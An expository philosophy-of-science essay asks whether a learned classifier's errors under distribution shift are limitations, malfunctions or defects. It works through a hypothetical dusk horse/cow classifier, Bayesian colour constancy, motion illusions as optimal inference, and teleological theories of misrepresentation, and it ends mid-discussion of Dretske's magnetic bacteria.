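# Are a Learned Model's Errors Under Distribution Shift Normal Functioning or Defects?

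## What the question asks and the terms it needs

A learned model is a program that gets its behaviour from examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. An image classifier, for instance, takes a picture and returns a label. Its developers adjust a large set of numbers until its labels match those on a collection of training pictures. Engineers call a difference between the training cases and later ones distribution shift, and models often do worse under it. A wrong answer under distribution shift may show that the model is defective, or it may be an answer that a sound model would also have given. Telling these apart is a problem for machine learning, and philosophers of perception and of engineering have worked on versions of it for decades.

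In a hypothetical example, a camera on a country road photographs animals, and a classifier labels each one "horse" or "cow". At dusk, horses and cows have the same silhouette. In the region where the developers collected their training pictures, 95% of these silhouettes were horses. Answering "horse" for every silhouette gives the fewest errors there, 5%, and the model learns that rule in training. Then the operator moves the camera to a cattle farm, where only 20% of the silhouettes are horses. The model has not changed, but its rule now gives the wrong answer for 80% of silhouettes.

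The arithmetic follows from Bayes' theorem, the rule for combining a piece of evidence with how common each possibility was to begin with. Write *s* for the silhouette. Then

P(horse | *s*) = P(*s* | horse) P(horse) / [P(*s* | horse) P(horse) + P(*s* | cow) P(cow)].

Both animals produce the silhouette equally often, so the two P(*s* | …) terms cancel, and the probability that a silhouette is a horse is just P(horse), the local share of horses. That share is 0.95 in the training region and 0.20 on the farm.

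An observer who calls the model on the farm broken because it gets four animals in five wrong may not be disagreeing with one who calls it fine because it does exactly what it did before. "Broken" and "fine" each cover several different claims.

### Error, malfunction, limitation and defect

An **error** is an output that is false or inaccurate, whatever its cause. If the model labels a cow "horse", that label is an error whether the cow is in the training region or on the farm.

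A **malfunction** is a departure from how the system works when it is intact. A cracked lens would be one, and so would a damaged file that swaps the model's two labels. An intact system can still err. Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2015), in *On malfunctioning software*, give the example of an anti-aircraft missile that works properly but misses its target. A malfunction can also reduce errors. The copy with the swapped labels answers "cow" to every silhouette, so on the cattle farm it errs 20% of the time, while the intact copy errs 80% of the time.

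Many authors use "malfunction" more broadly than this. Ganson, in *Sensory malfunctions, limitations, and trade-offs*, applies it to any failure of a sensory system to perform its biological function. This includes what the philosopher Mohan Matthen calls normal misperception, an error that an intact perceptual system makes in ordinary conditions because its cues are imperfect. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), which covers providers' reporting of serious incidents with high-risk AI systems, uses the term more broadly still. It counts as a malfunction any failure of a function to perform as intended, and any failure to uphold the performance that the provider stated in its technical documentation. Its examples of "incidents or malfunctions" include misclassifications and significant drops in accuracy. By that standard, if a provider had stated 95% accuracy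 for uses that included cattle farms, lower accuracy on those farms would be a malfunction even if every part of the system was intact.

Floridi and colleagues, by contrast, doubt that software can malfunction in the strict sense. They argue that all copies of a program share one design, so one copy can't be less reliable than another unless the hardware fails, and any other failure is a design error for which the designer is responsible. De Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can't Software Malfunction?*, reply that this view assumes that the engineer has complete control over a self-contained product. They argue that modern software is too complex for any technique to find every fault in it, and that so many people and processes help create and run it that its performance can vary without a hardware failure or a design error. The dispute has limited bearing on the dusk case, because on either view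 the intact classifier on the cattle farm runs just as it did before the move.

A **limitation** is an error that even the best possible observer would make with the same information and under the same constraints. Vision scientists call this hypothetical observer an ideal observer, and Ganson uses it to distinguish what a sensory system cannot do from what it fails to do. He gives the example of colour matching. Eyes have only a few types of colour receptor, so lights with different mixtures of wavelengths can stimulate them identically. An observer who calls those lights the same has not performed badly, given such eyes.

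In the training region, the model's 5% error rate is a limitation, since nobody who saw only the silhouette could do better. The farm is a harder case because the result depends on what the observer knows. An ideal observer who has only the silhouette and the training region's mix of animals answers "horse" and errs 80% of the time. An ideal observer who knows the farm's own mix answers "cow" and errs 20% of the time, the lowest rate possible there from silhouettes alone. Ganson requires the relevant observer to share the goal, information and constraints of the real one. Much of the disagreement is about whether a model's "information" includes facts about the place where it is installed.

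A **defect** is a shortcoming that a stated standard says the system should not have. A system can have a defect without malfunctioning. Floridi and colleagues describe a gas range that scorched the floor beneath it although no part had failed, because the makers had never installed an adequate heat shield. They call this a "misfunction" of the whole product type, though they count it as a kind of malfunction. The standard has to be stated because calling something a defect has no content without one. In *Miscomputation in software* (2017), a philosophical dialogue, the speakers argue over a bad output from Google Translate. One of them says that if the training data are just another input to the program, a bad result caused by unsuitable data is neither a failure of the program nor a mistake in its specification. If the data are separate from the program, the speaker adds, someone has to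 write a specification for the data too. The translation is wrong on both accounts, but only the second calls for a standard that the data could fail to meet.

"Normal" also needs care, because it can mean usual or working as it should. The two often coincide, which makes them easy to confuse. Floridi and colleagues note that a cheap dart gun is in working order if it hits as often as other guns of its type, but that a broken gun must not be judged sound by comparing it with other broken guns. Errors can be usual too. Rubner, in *Theories of perceptual content and cases of reliable spatial misperception*, discusses perceptual states that are inaccurate every time they occur under normal conditions. On the cattle farm, the classifier usually errs at dusk, but that frequency alone doesn't show whether it is working as it should. Theories of biological function disagree about what sets that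 standard.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

The technical literature sorts shifts by which probabilities change. In what follows, *x* is the input and *y* is the correct label. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) defines three standard kinds of shift and ties the definitions to the direction of cause and effect. In credit card fraud, the cardholder's behaviour (*x*) determines whether there is fraud (*y*), whereas in medical diagnosis, the disease (*y*) produces the symptoms (*x*).

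| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift (in the inputs) | P(*x*) | P(*y* given *x*) | Spending habits change, but the same pattern of spending still amounts to fraud |
| Prior probability shift, or label shift (in the mix of labels) | P(*y*) | P(*x* given *y*) | A disease becomes more common, with the same symptoms |
| Concept shift (in the relation between input and label) | P(*y* given *x*) where inputs cause labels; P(*x* given *y*) where labels cause inputs | P(*x*) or P(*y*) respectively | Doctors revise the criteria for a diagnosis |

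The dusk example is a prior probability shift. The animal causes the silhouette, and cows at dusk look the same on the farm as they did in the training region. Only the proportions of animals differ.

This is not concept shift, even though the right bet for the same silhouette has changed from "horse" to "cow". P(*y* given *x*) changes under both kinds of shift, as a table in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) shows, so that change cannot distinguish them. The distinction affects how much we can expect of a model. Under concept shift, the link between inputs and labels itself changes, and according to the same paper, no learning method can be robust to arbitrary changes of that sort. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the extreme case, in which all cats become "dogs" overnight and all dogs become "cats" while the pictures stay the same, so nobody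 could detect the change from the pictures alone.

The names for these shifts are not fully settled. Moreno-Torres and colleagues found published definitions of covariate shift that contradict each other, with some requiring P(*y* given *x*) to stay fixed and one requiring it to differ. Engineers also can't always tell which kind of shift has occurred. *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022) considers a case where it is impossible to know beforehand whether the inputs or the label mix has shifted, although the two assumptions often lead to clearly different estimates.

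In the dusk example, every picture is the same silhouette before and after the move, so a monitor that compared new pictures with old ones would find no difference. The textbook chapter describes a common method for estimating a new label mix without new labels. It uses the rates at which the model confused one label with another on old data to solve for the mix that would produce the model's current label frequencies. The method fails here because the dusk classifier returns "horse" for every silhouette, so its outputs are consistent with any mix, and finding the new one requires counting the animals directly.

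### Two kinds of underdetermination

Underdetermination means that the available information is compatible with more than one answer. It can arise in a single input or in the training data, and the two cases have different remedies.

A silhouette that fits both a horse and a cow is an underdetermined input. A million more silhouettes would not help, because none of them contains the missing information.

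Several rules can fit all the training examples and still disagree on new ones. The textbook chapter describes a company that wanted a roadside detector for self-driving cars and added synthetic pictures from a video game engine to its training data. The detector did very well on test pictures from the same engine but failed badly in a real car. The engine had drawn every roadside with the same simple texture, so the rules "find the roadside" and "find that texture" gave identical answers on the rendered pictures, and the detector learned the second rule. A photograph of a real road may well contain enough information to find the roadside, but the company lacked training pictures on which the two rules gave different answers.

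In a medical example from the same chapter, a startup wanted a blood test for a disease that mainly affects older men, and it took its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could have separated the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels or diet without learning anything about the disease.

The dusk example has a little of this as well. Training data from a single region fit the rule "a dark silhouette is a horse" and the rule "answer with whichever animal is more common here" equally well. The two rules give different answers only on the farm. But a model whose only input is the picture cannot follow the second rule, so in this case both the training data and the input lack needed information.

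### What depends on the verdict

When the farm camera is wrong four times in five, the sensible fix depends on the kind of failure. A cracked lens needs replacing, but if the label mix is out of date, a correction may be enough. *Shift Happens* (2021) describes a standard correction that uses Bayes' theorem to convert the model's old probabilities into new ones once the new mix is known. In the dusk case, this means multiplying the model's 0.95 for "horse" by 0.20/0.95 and its 0.05 for "cow" by 0.80/0.05, which gives 0.20 and 0.80. The answer changes to "cow" and the error rate falls from 80% to 20%, with no retraining.

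No correction of this sort removes the last 20%. For that, the operator needs different data, perhaps from a heat-sensing camera, or can restrict the system to daylight or let the model abstain, that is, return "uncertain" instead of a label. A person must then go and look whenever the model abstains, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong label does. An operator who mistakes a limitation for a malfunction will pay for repairs that cannot help. It is also a mistake to dismiss the whole 80% as unavoidable, because a count of the herd would have made an improvement possible.

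Meek (2016), in *A Characterization of Prediction Errors*, bases a classification on this link between diagnosis and remedy. He sorts prediction errors into mislabelling, representation, learner and boundary errors, proves that these four types cover every case, and ties each to a deficiency that someone could in principle fix. His proof does not establish whether a fix is practical or whether anyone was at fault for its absence.

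Whether we call an error normal functioning or a defect also affects what errors we expect next. Safety engineers distinguish random errors, which occur unpredictably but at a known rate, from systematic errors, which follow from a fixed cause. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) cites the car industry's safety standard ISO 26262, which says that only a change to the design, the manufacturing process or something similar can remove a systematic error. According to the white paper, the standard treats software errors as systematic only, but learned models need norms for both types.

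The dusk classifier's errors look random when counted per silhouette in the training region, about 5 in every 100 and in no particular order. They are systematic when counted per cow, because the classifier mislabels every cow at dusk. A cracked lens on one camera is weak evidence about the next camera, but every copy of the program contains the rule "silhouette means horse", so a single mislabelled cow at dusk is enough to predict the next one at any site where the program is installed.

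## How perceptual systems settle ambiguous input

The dusk classifier resolves an ambiguous silhouette by always naming the animal that was more common in training. Human vision also resolves ambiguous input by relying on what is usually true, and when that doesn't hold, the result can be an illusion. Seeing an illusion isn't a sign of bad eyesight, so illusions seem like a good precedent for calling some of a model's errors normal. How good a precedent they are depends on why they occur, and vision scientists disagree about that.

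### Colour constancy step by step

A white cup half in shadow looks white all over, although the shaded half sends much less light to the eye. This is colour constancy, one of several perceptual constancies. In each, a property such as colour, size or shape seems unchanged although the stimulation of the senses changes. Cohen gives other examples in *Perceptual Constancy*. A penny looks round even when viewed at an angle, and a voice seems equally loud from a metre away and from across the room.

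Constancy is hard to achieve because the light from a surface has two causes. It equals the surface's reflectance (the share of light that it reflects) times the illumination that falls on it:

light at the eye = reflectance × illumination.

Suppose the light reaching the eye has a value of 20, in arbitrary units. A dark surface in bright light would produce this value (reflectance 0.2 × illumination 100), and so would a pale surface in shade (0.8 × 25). Any illumination of 20 or more fits, given the right reflectance, because one equation cannot determine two unknowns. Vision scientists call this an inverse problem because the visual system must infer separate causes from their combined effect. The same problem arises in full colour vision for several types of receptor.

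A scene with several surfaces gives the visual system more information to use, provided it can assume something about scenes in general. Cohen describes Buchsbaum's 1980 model, which assumes that the median lightness in a scene belongs to a middle-grey surface. The table applies this assumption to a made-up scene with five surfaces, with 0.5 as the reflectance of middle grey.

| Scene | True illumination | True reflectances | Light at the eye | Estimated illumination | Estimated reflectance of the surface that sends 20 |
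|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed surfaces in sunlight | 100 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 | 20, 30, 50, 70, 80 | 50 / 0.5 = 100 | 0.2 (correct) |
| The same surfaces in shade | 25 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 | 5, 7.5, 12.5, 17.5, 20 | 12.5 / 0.5 = 25 | 0.8 (correct) |
| A heap of coal in sunlight | 100 | 0.05, 0.075, 0.125, 0.175, 0.2 | 5, 7.5, 12.5, 17.5, 20 | 12.5 / 0.5 = 25 | 0.8 (true value 0.2) |

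The assumption holds for the mixed surfaces, so dividing each value by the estimated illumination gives every surface its true reflectance. A value of 20 comes out as a dark surface in sunlight and a pale one in shade. With the coal, the median surface reflects 0.125 instead of 0.5, so the estimated illumination is four times too low and every reflectance comes out four times too high, even though nothing in the calculation has broken. The coal in sunlight also sends the eye the same five values as the mixed surfaces in shade, so no other calculation on those values could get both scenes right. Other information might help, such as shadows, highlights and the light that surfaces reflect onto one another, which Cohen lists among the cues that researchers have proposed for estimating illumination.

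Different assumptions fail under different conditions. Some models assume that the lightest surface in view is white. If white has a reflectance of 1, these models estimate the illumination on the mixed surfaces as 80 in sunlight and 20 in shade. The darkest surface then gets the same wrong estimate in both scenes, 0.25 (20/80 and 5/20), although its true reflectance is 0.2.

Many theorists now express such assumptions as probabilities. In the Bayesian models that Cohen describes, the visual system first selects the most probable illumination, given the light it receives and how common each kind of illumination is. It then selects the most probable surfaces in the same way. For a single value of 20 with only two possible causes, the calculation is the same as for the dusk silhouette. If dark surfaces in bright light produce that value three times as often as pale surfaces in shade, the best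 answer is "dark", and it is wrong a quarter of the time.

Human colour constancy is only partial, and how much of it people show depends partly on what an experimenter asks them to do. Cohen reports a 1986 experiment in which Arend and Reeves had people adjust a patch under one light until it matched a patch under another. The same people gave very different matches when told to match hue and saturation than when told to make the patch look as if it came from the same piece of paper as the other. Apparently they could see both that the light differed and that the surface was the same.

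General intelligence doesn't seem necessary for any of this. Goldfish and honeybees have colour constancy, and so do human infants by about 20 weeks. Knowledge can still help, since people have better colour constancy for familiar things such as fruits and vegetables.

### Burge's formation principles

The philosopher Tyler Burge built a theory of perception on findings like these in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010). He distinguishes the proximal stimulus, the pattern of stimulation at the sense organs, from the distal cause, the thing in the world that produced it. Many distal causes can produce the same proximal stimulus. A perceptual system settles on one of them according to laws that Burge calls "formation principles", which favour some possible causes over others.

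Adams and Maher, in *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception*, explain why this usually works. Animals live in certain kinds of surroundings and move around them in certain ways, so many of the causes that could produce a stimulus almost never do. For example, as someone walks around a square table, its image on the retina changes shape. A table that kept changing shape could produce the same series of images, but such tables are rare enough that the visual system can disregard the possibility.

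Formation principles describe what happens in the visual system, but neither the perceiver nor the system consults them. In its review of the book, Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews repeats Burge's comparison with the solar system, which follows Kepler's laws without representing them. This part of the theory applies fairly easily to learned models. The dusk classifier's outputs can follow the rule "silhouettes are horses" even if the classifier doesn't contain that sentence.

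Burge argues more broadly that constancy distinguishes perception from mere sensory response. Adams and Maher illustrate the difference with shivering, which indicates that a mammal's own core temperature has fallen. A shape constancy mechanism gives one response to many different retinal images, and that response tracks the shape of an object at a distance. For Burge, a perceptual state can be accurate or inaccurate because constancy separates the object from its effects on the body. He holds that constancy is sufficient for perception and conjectures that it is also necessary.

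On this account, people misperceive when a formation principle favours the normal cause of a stimulus but something else caused it. The coal heap is an example, because the mechanism is intact but the scene is unlike those for which the mechanism's assumption works.

The dusk classifier fits Burge's account only in part. Its rule favours one of two possible causes, and the cattle farm is unusual for its training region. But the classifier gives one answer to one pattern, so it has nothing like perceptual constancy. A classifier that recognised the same horse near and far, in sunlight and in shade, would come closer to Burge's account.

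### Whether constancy supplies a standard of correctness

Adams and Maher deny that constancy mechanisms alone can make a state accurate or inaccurate. They draw on the philosopher John Haugeland, who held that recognising something, unlike merely responding to it, is an act one can get wrong.

Adams and Maher first compare a shiver with a constancy mechanism. Each has the function of indicating something, and each can misfire. An animal may shiver, for example, when its temperature has not dropped. The remaining difference is that the shiver indicates a state of the body and the constancy mechanism a state of the surroundings, and Adams and Maher see no reason why distance should matter. Burge says that constancy separates appearance from reality, but they reply that a retinal image is as real as the table that caused it. They also doubt that variation in the image is what distinguishes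 perception. A sphere projects the same image from every line of sight, and it would be odd to conclude that people perceive cubes but not spheres.

Adams and Maher's other argument concerns where the standard comes from. They say a system is "originally" beholden to a norm if it can change its own behaviour in response to its own failures, and otherwise only "derivatively" beholden. Someone who thinks "I should shut my mouth" is originally beholden because they can act on the thought. A window that should be shut is derivatively beholden, since a person has to shut it. They argue that constancy mechanisms are also only derivatively beholden, and their evidence is under-constancy, the tendency of intact mechanisms to produce estimates partway between the real property and the proximal stimulus. Size constancy mechanisms, for example, produce predictable errors and have no means of correcting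 them.

Adams and Maher's test does not require a system to correct, or even detect, every error. They also allow that a constancy mechanism can be part of a larger system that passes. Vervet monkeys may be an example, because some evidence suggests that adults punish infants for false alarm calls and reward them for correct ones.

Burge can answer much of this. His reason for treating perception differently from a shiver has more to do with explanation than with distance. According to the Notre Dame review, he accepts that philosophers can assign accuracy conditions to a thermostat, but he thinks those conditions explain nothing about what it does. Vision scientists, by contrast, can't say what a shape constancy mechanism achieves without mentioning the shapes of objects. He could also answer the point about spheres by saying that constancy is a general capacity, since the mechanism that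 handles spheres also handles changes of distance and lighting, which do alter the image.

The self-correction test also seems to rest on a confusion between being wrong and being able to correct the error. If a lump of coal looks pale grey to someone, the percept is inaccurate whether or not they later correct it. Burge similarly separates accuracy from usefulness. A predator detector that goes off too often may help an animal survive, for instance by making it stronger and more agile, but it is still wrong each time it goes off when no predator is there.

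Some of the vision-science models that Cohen describes pose a harder problem for Burge. In these models, the visual system achieves colour constancy by comparing two signals and checking whether a change of lighting could account for the difference between them, without a separate estimate of the surface. If human vision works like this, constancy does not by itself show that vision represents the reflectance of a surface. A percept could still be right or wrong about whether two surfaces match, but that is a more modest kind of accuracy.

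The dispute matters for learned models because it raises the question of who sets the standard they are held to. A classifier whose parameters no longer change cannot respond to its own mistakes, so by Adams and Maher's test it is beholden to a standard only derivatively, through the people who train and use it. Errors did change the classifier during training, but people chose the labels that determined what counted as an error. Both sides can still agree that "horse" is a false label for a cow, but neither theory of constancy establishes whether the classifier ought to have avoided the mistake.

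### Illusions as shortcuts

If an illusion comes from a rough shortcut, a better visual system with the same input might avoid it. If it comes from the best possible use of the input, it is a limitation, like the classifier's 5% error rate in its training region.

The neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran sees perception as a collection of heuristics, or shortcuts, that work well enough in ordinary surroundings. In *The Perception of Apparent Motion*, he describes how vision resolves ambiguous motion with "tricks" that reflect built-in knowledge of the physical world. A summary of another of his articles in Scientific American gives an example from shading, where the brain simplifies the task of seeing three-dimensional shape by assuming a single light source.

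In one of Ramachandran's experiments with Anstis, two dots appear at diagonally opposite corners of a square, vanish, and reappear at the other two corners, over and over. The display is equally consistent with horizontal and vertical motion. Churchland, Ramachandran and Sejnowski report in *A Critique of Pure Vision* that when several of these squares appear together, observers always see all the dots move the same way. If each square's ambiguity were settled independently by chance, six squares would agree only about 3% of the time (2 × (½)⁶), so the visual system must use information from more than one square to settle the motion.

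In another display, a dot blinks on and off to the left of a solid square. Alone, it appears only to blink. When dots above and below it jump to the right, observers see the middle dot move right behind the square too, although nothing in the display ever appears there. People also see the lone dot move behind the square if a tone plays in the left ear as the dot comes on and in the right ear as it goes off.

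These experiments are good evidence that vision uses context, including information from other senses, to resolve ambiguity, but weaker evidence that it uses shortcuts to do so. Dots that move at the same moment often belong to one object, so an observer who used probabilities correctly might also see them move together.

Churchland and her co-authors also argue that vision serves action and represents in detail only what is immediately relevant. They note that an animal takes longer to recognise something uncommon at dusk, such as a skunk in the bushes, than a dog in full light, and that it can recognise things better by moving its eyes, ears or whiskers. An animal can therefore often get more input before settling on an answer, whereas the camera on the cattle farm cannot move closer.

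### Illusions as optimal inference

Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson (2002), in *Motion illusions as optimal percepts*, started from a set of motion illusions that seemed to need several different rules to explain them. Motion is ambiguous because a small stretch of a moving edge shows only its motion at right angles to the edge. The visual system has to combine measurements from edges at different angles, and researchers had proposed several rules for how it does this. One rule finds the single motion consistent with all the edges. Another averages the motions at right angles to the edges, which can give the wrong direction.

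People's reports don't follow either rule consistently. A thin rhombus moving horizontally appears to move horizontally when its contrast with the background is high, and diagonally when the contrast is low. A fat rhombus appears to move horizontally at both contrasts. Weiss and colleagues object to explaining this by saying that vision averages for thin, faint shapes and uses the other rule for the rest, because a complicated enough combination of rules could fit any experiment.

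Their alternative assumes that the measurements contain noise and that slow motions are more common than fast ones. They used Bayes' rule to combine these assumptions into an ideal observer for motion.

The case of a single speed in one dimension shows how it works. Let *v* be the true speed, *m* the measured speed and σ² the variance of the measurement noise. Before any measurement, speeds follow a bell curve around zero with variance σₚ², which is the prior. Negative values stand for motion in the opposite direction. Bayes' rule multiplies the two bell curves:

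P(*v* | *m*) ∝ exp(−(*m* − *v*)² / 2σ²) × exp(−*v*² / 2σₚ²).

This is highest where (*m* − *v*) / σ² = *v* / σₚ², and solving for *v* gives

estimate = *m* × σₚ² / (σₚ² + σ²).

The estimate is always a fraction of the measurement, and the fraction shrinks as the noise grows. If the measured speed is 10 degrees of visual angle per second, the prior variance is 36, and high contrast gives a noise variance of 4, the estimate is 10 × 36/40 = 9. In the model of Weiss and colleagues, the noise variance is inversely proportional to the square of the contrast. Cutting the contrast to a third therefore raises the noise variance ninefold, to 36, and lowers the estimate to 10 × 36/72 = 5. The same measured motion looks much slower at low contrast because the measurement is less reliable and the prior counts for more.

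This bias reduces average error if the prior is right. At low contrast, an observer who used each measurement as the estimate would have an average squared error of 36, equal to the noise variance, while the ideal observer's is 18. The ideal observer underestimates fast motions, but it makes up for this because noise misleads it less often when things are slow or still.

The advantage depends on the mix of speeds. Suppose the observer moves to a place where everything travels at 20 degrees per second but keeps the old prior. At low contrast its estimates now average 10, and its average squared error is 109 (a squared bias of 100, plus 9 from the remaining noise), three times that of the observer who trusts the raw measurement. The dusk classifier has the same problem on the cattle farm. Drivers may face a version of it too, since Weiss and colleagues suggest that the effect of low contrast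 on perceived speed may explain why drivers tend to speed up in fog.

The same reasoning explains the thin rhombus. Its edges are nearly parallel, so at low contrast, measurements from them don't determine the overall motion well. The diagonal motion is slower than the true one, so the prior shifts the estimate towards it. A fat rhombus has edges at very different angles, which constrain the motion much better, so the prior has less influence.

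Weiss and colleagues compared the model with published results on moving gratings, lines and plaids (patterns made of two overlapping gratings), and it reproduced a wide range of effects. In one experiment on low-contrast plaids, people saw certain patterns move about 55 degrees away from the true direction, and the model, an ideal observer, made a similar error. The model had one adjustable number, the ratio of the noise to the spread of the prior, which the researchers set by hand for each experiment and kept fixed across that experiment's conditions. Changing this ratio a hundredfold did not alter the qualitative predictions for the rhombus, and no value could make the model predict that people would be more accurate about thin rhombuses than about fat ones.

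The basic model predicts the wrong curve for how perceived speed depends on contrast, and it needed an extra step that converts physical contrast into perceived contrast to fit the data better. Weiss and colleagues also had no direct evidence that slow motions are more common or that their simple model of the noise is correct. Their claim that the illusions are optimal therefore depends on assumptions they found reasonable but had not checked.

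### What could separate the two accounts

An illusion by itself rarely shows which account of it is right. Scientific American's *Faster Than the Speed of Vision* discusses an illusion of motion in random patterns that one camp attributes to shortcuts in the brain and the other to a mistaken model of what is happening in the world. Geisler noted in a commentary on the work of Weiss and colleagues that earlier researchers typically attributed the effects of contrast on perceived motion to some imprecise neural mechanism. Weiss and colleagues interpreted the same observations differently.

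Weiss and colleagues propose a test based on differences between people. If a single ratio of noise to prior produces all these illusions, someone who greatly underestimates the speed of faint gratings should also make larger errors about the direction of certain plaids. There would be no reason to expect this correlation if the illusions came from a set of independent tricks. Finding it would not be decisive, though, because a person with noisy eyesight might do worse with any method.

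A stronger test would set the model's parameters before looking at the illusions. Weiss and colleagues suggest estimating the prior from the motions that occur in the world. If the prior that fits people's errors differed greatly from the measured one, their perception might be coherent, but it would not be optimal for their surroundings. Hurlimann, Kiper and Carandini measured how each person's visual system responds to contrast in a separate task, put the results into the model, and found general agreement with that person's judgements of speed. This supports the model better than a curve fitted after the fact, but they did not measure the prior.

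Experimenters could also change the mix of speeds that people see. If long exposure to fast motion reduced people's bias towards slow motion by roughly the amount the formula predicts, that would be evidence for inference, because a fixed trick would leave the bias unchanged. It would not show that the brain calculates with probabilities, since a simple mechanism with an adjustable setting could behave the same way.

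The accounts are more alike than the words "tricks" and "optimal" suggest. Ramachandran's tricks reflect knowledge of the physical world, and so does a prior. Weiss and colleagues say that their model does not specify how the brain carries out the calculation, so vision could use a simple rule to get a nearly optimal answer. The disagreement is over how much accuracy the simple rule loses, which may vary from one illusion to the next. Gregory (2005), in *The Medawar Lecture 2001 Knowledge for vision*, distinguishes illusions caused by misapplied knowledge from those caused by the physiology of the visual system.

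Calling an error an "illusion" therefore does little to classify it. Even an illusion that every healthy person sees may not be a limitation, because a better rule might remove it. Matthen's term "normal misperception" applies to such an illusion whether or not it is a limitation.

### Constancies and illusions in trained networks

Weiss and colleagues wrote their assumptions into the model by hand. A network trained on pictures has to learn its assumptions from them, so one can ask whether it makes the same errors as people.

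Storrs, Anderson and Fleming studied this for gloss in *Unsupervised learning predicts human perception and misperception of gloss* (2021). Gloss poses the same problem as colour, because material, shape and lighting together determine what a shiny surface looks like. They trained networks to learn the statistical structure of computer-generated pictures of surfaces, without labels for gloss or lighting. The networks' internal representations nevertheless came to group the pictures by reflectance and illumination.

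The researchers then used those representations to estimate how glossy each surface was. The estimates predicted human judgements better than the true gloss did, including which pictures would mislead people. They also matched human judgements better than estimates from networks trained on correct gloss labels. Human-like errors can therefore arise from learning what pictures are like, without a built-in rule for gloss. The experiment does not show that these errors are the smallest possible, and a developer who wants accurate gloss measurements has no particular reason to want a network that makes them.

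Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, can make errors that have little to do with perception. In *The Illusion-Illusion* (2024), Tomer Ullman gave such models versions of famous illusions altered to remove the illusion. In some, circles looked different in size because they really were. Many of the models available at the time mistook these pictures for real illusions.

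An ideal observer would not make this mistake, because the picture contains all the information needed to compare the circles. A more likely explanation is a gap in the training data, like the one that misled the roadside detector that had learned to find a texture. Pictures with this layout usually come with text describing the circles as equal, so a model could learn to repeat that answer without comparing them. A correct answer about the famous version is therefore weak evidence that a model has compared the circles, and a tester also needs to show it the altered version.

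## Misrepresentation and malfunction in theories of biological function

The dusk classifier is wrong about a cow only if its answer means "horse". If the answer meant "horse, or cow at dusk", the classifier would be right about every silhouette on the cattle farm. People can settle what the answer means by pointing to the word on the screen. Nobody attached words to the states of an animal's brain, so many philosophers who want to explain how an animal can be wrong use biological function to determine what those states mean. Function also helps explain malfunction, because a system can only fail at something it has the function of doing.

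### Why correlation leaves no room for error

The simplest theory is that a state represents whatever causes it. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the crude causal theory. It makes error impossible, because anything that causes a state becomes part of what the state represents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of someone who glimpses crumpled paper blowing down the street and takes it for a cat. Since the paper caused the "cat" state, the theory implies that the state means "cat or crumpled paper" and is therefore accurate.

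Philosophers call this the disjunction problem because the meaning becomes a list joined by "or". Toribio (2008), in *Normativity*, borrows an example from Fodor that is nearly the same as the dusk case. In it, a state could mean either "cow" or "cow or horse in the dark".

Fred Dretske, a philosopher who spent much of the 1980s on the problem, started from a stricter relation than causation. In his definition, a state *R* indicates a condition *C* only if

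P(*C* | *R*) = 1,

given certain background conditions. A ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door if, in that neighbourhood, someone always is. If squirrels took to ringing doorbells, it would stop indicating this. By the same definition, the classifier's answer "horse" never indicated a horse at dusk, even in the training region, where the probability was only 0.95. It did indicate "horse or cow".

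Rubner (2022), in *Normal-proper functions in the philosophy of mind*, describes a weaker relation that is now more common, in which a state carries information about a condition if it changes the probability of that condition. Suppose that half of the cattle farm's pictures are taken in daylight, when the classifier makes no mistakes, and half at dusk. Then 60% of its answers are "horse" (10% from horses in daylight and 50% from dusk), and a third of those are right. The answer raises the probability of a horse from 0.20 to 0.33, so it carries information about horses even though it is usually wrong. But it also raises the probability of dusk from 0.50 to 0.83, so these correlations don't determine whether the answer means "horse" or "dusk".

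### Functions that come from selection

In teleological theories, a state represents what it has the function of indicating. This provides a standard for misrepresentation, because a thing can have a function that it fails to perform. For example, a heart that cannot pump blood still has the function of pumping it.

The usual account of function is historical. A part's selected-effect function is whatever earlier parts of the same type did that led natural selection to favour them. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only pumping helped ancestral animals survive and reproduce, so only pumping is a function. A particular heart's function doesn't depend on what that heart can do today.

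The definition of function has to include selection, which Larry Wright's analysis from the 1970s left out. He proposed that the function of *X* is *Z* if *Z* results from *X*'s being there, and *X* is there because it results in *Z*. The Stanford entry describes a counterexample that Wright came to accept. A man grips a live electric pole, and the current keeps him from letting go. His grip persists because it lets the current through him, so under Wright's formula the grip's function is to let the current through.

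A trait's function depends on its recent history. A penguin's flippers descend from wings, but they no longer have the function of flight. Selection need not take generations. Dretske thought that conditioning could give an internal state a function within an animal's lifetime, and most historical theorists accept that artefacts get their functions from people's choices.

Typicality theories define a part's function without reference to its history, as the way parts of its type typically contribute to survival or reproduction when they contribute at all. This gives sperm the function of fertilising eggs, although few ever do, and it would give hearts a function even if the world had begun five minutes ago. But if function depends on what is typical now, and every heart in a species suddenly became unable to pump, it is unclear whether those hearts would be failing at their function or would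 no longer have one. The dart guns of Floridi and colleagues raised the same difficulty.

A historical function allows for error, but Dretske's strict definition of indicating makes error hard to accommodate. Selection can favour a state for indicating something only if earlier states of that type did indicate it. If indicating requires a probability of 1, states of that type can never have been wrong during selection, and Fodor doubted that this condition often holds. A horse detector that evolved where 5% of dusk silhouettes were cows would not meet it. At dusk, selection could have favoured the detector only for indicating "horse or cow", so the disjunction problem returns. A teleological theory therefore does better with the weaker relation, in which a state only has to change the probabilities.

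### Dretske's magnetic bacteria

In a 1986 article, Dretske looked for the simplest possible case of misrepresentation in nature and chose water-dwelling bacteria whose internal magnets, called magnetosomes, line them up with the earth's magnetic field. *South-Seeking Magnetic Bacteria* explains that in the northern hemisphere the field slopes downward towards the north, so a bacterium that swims towards magnetic north also swims down to the mud, away from oxygen that would poison it. In the southern hemisphere the field slopes upward towards the north, so a northern bacterium transplanted there would swim up into the oxygen. A bar magnet can also draw the bacteria off course, and microbiologists have used one to collect them into a pellet.

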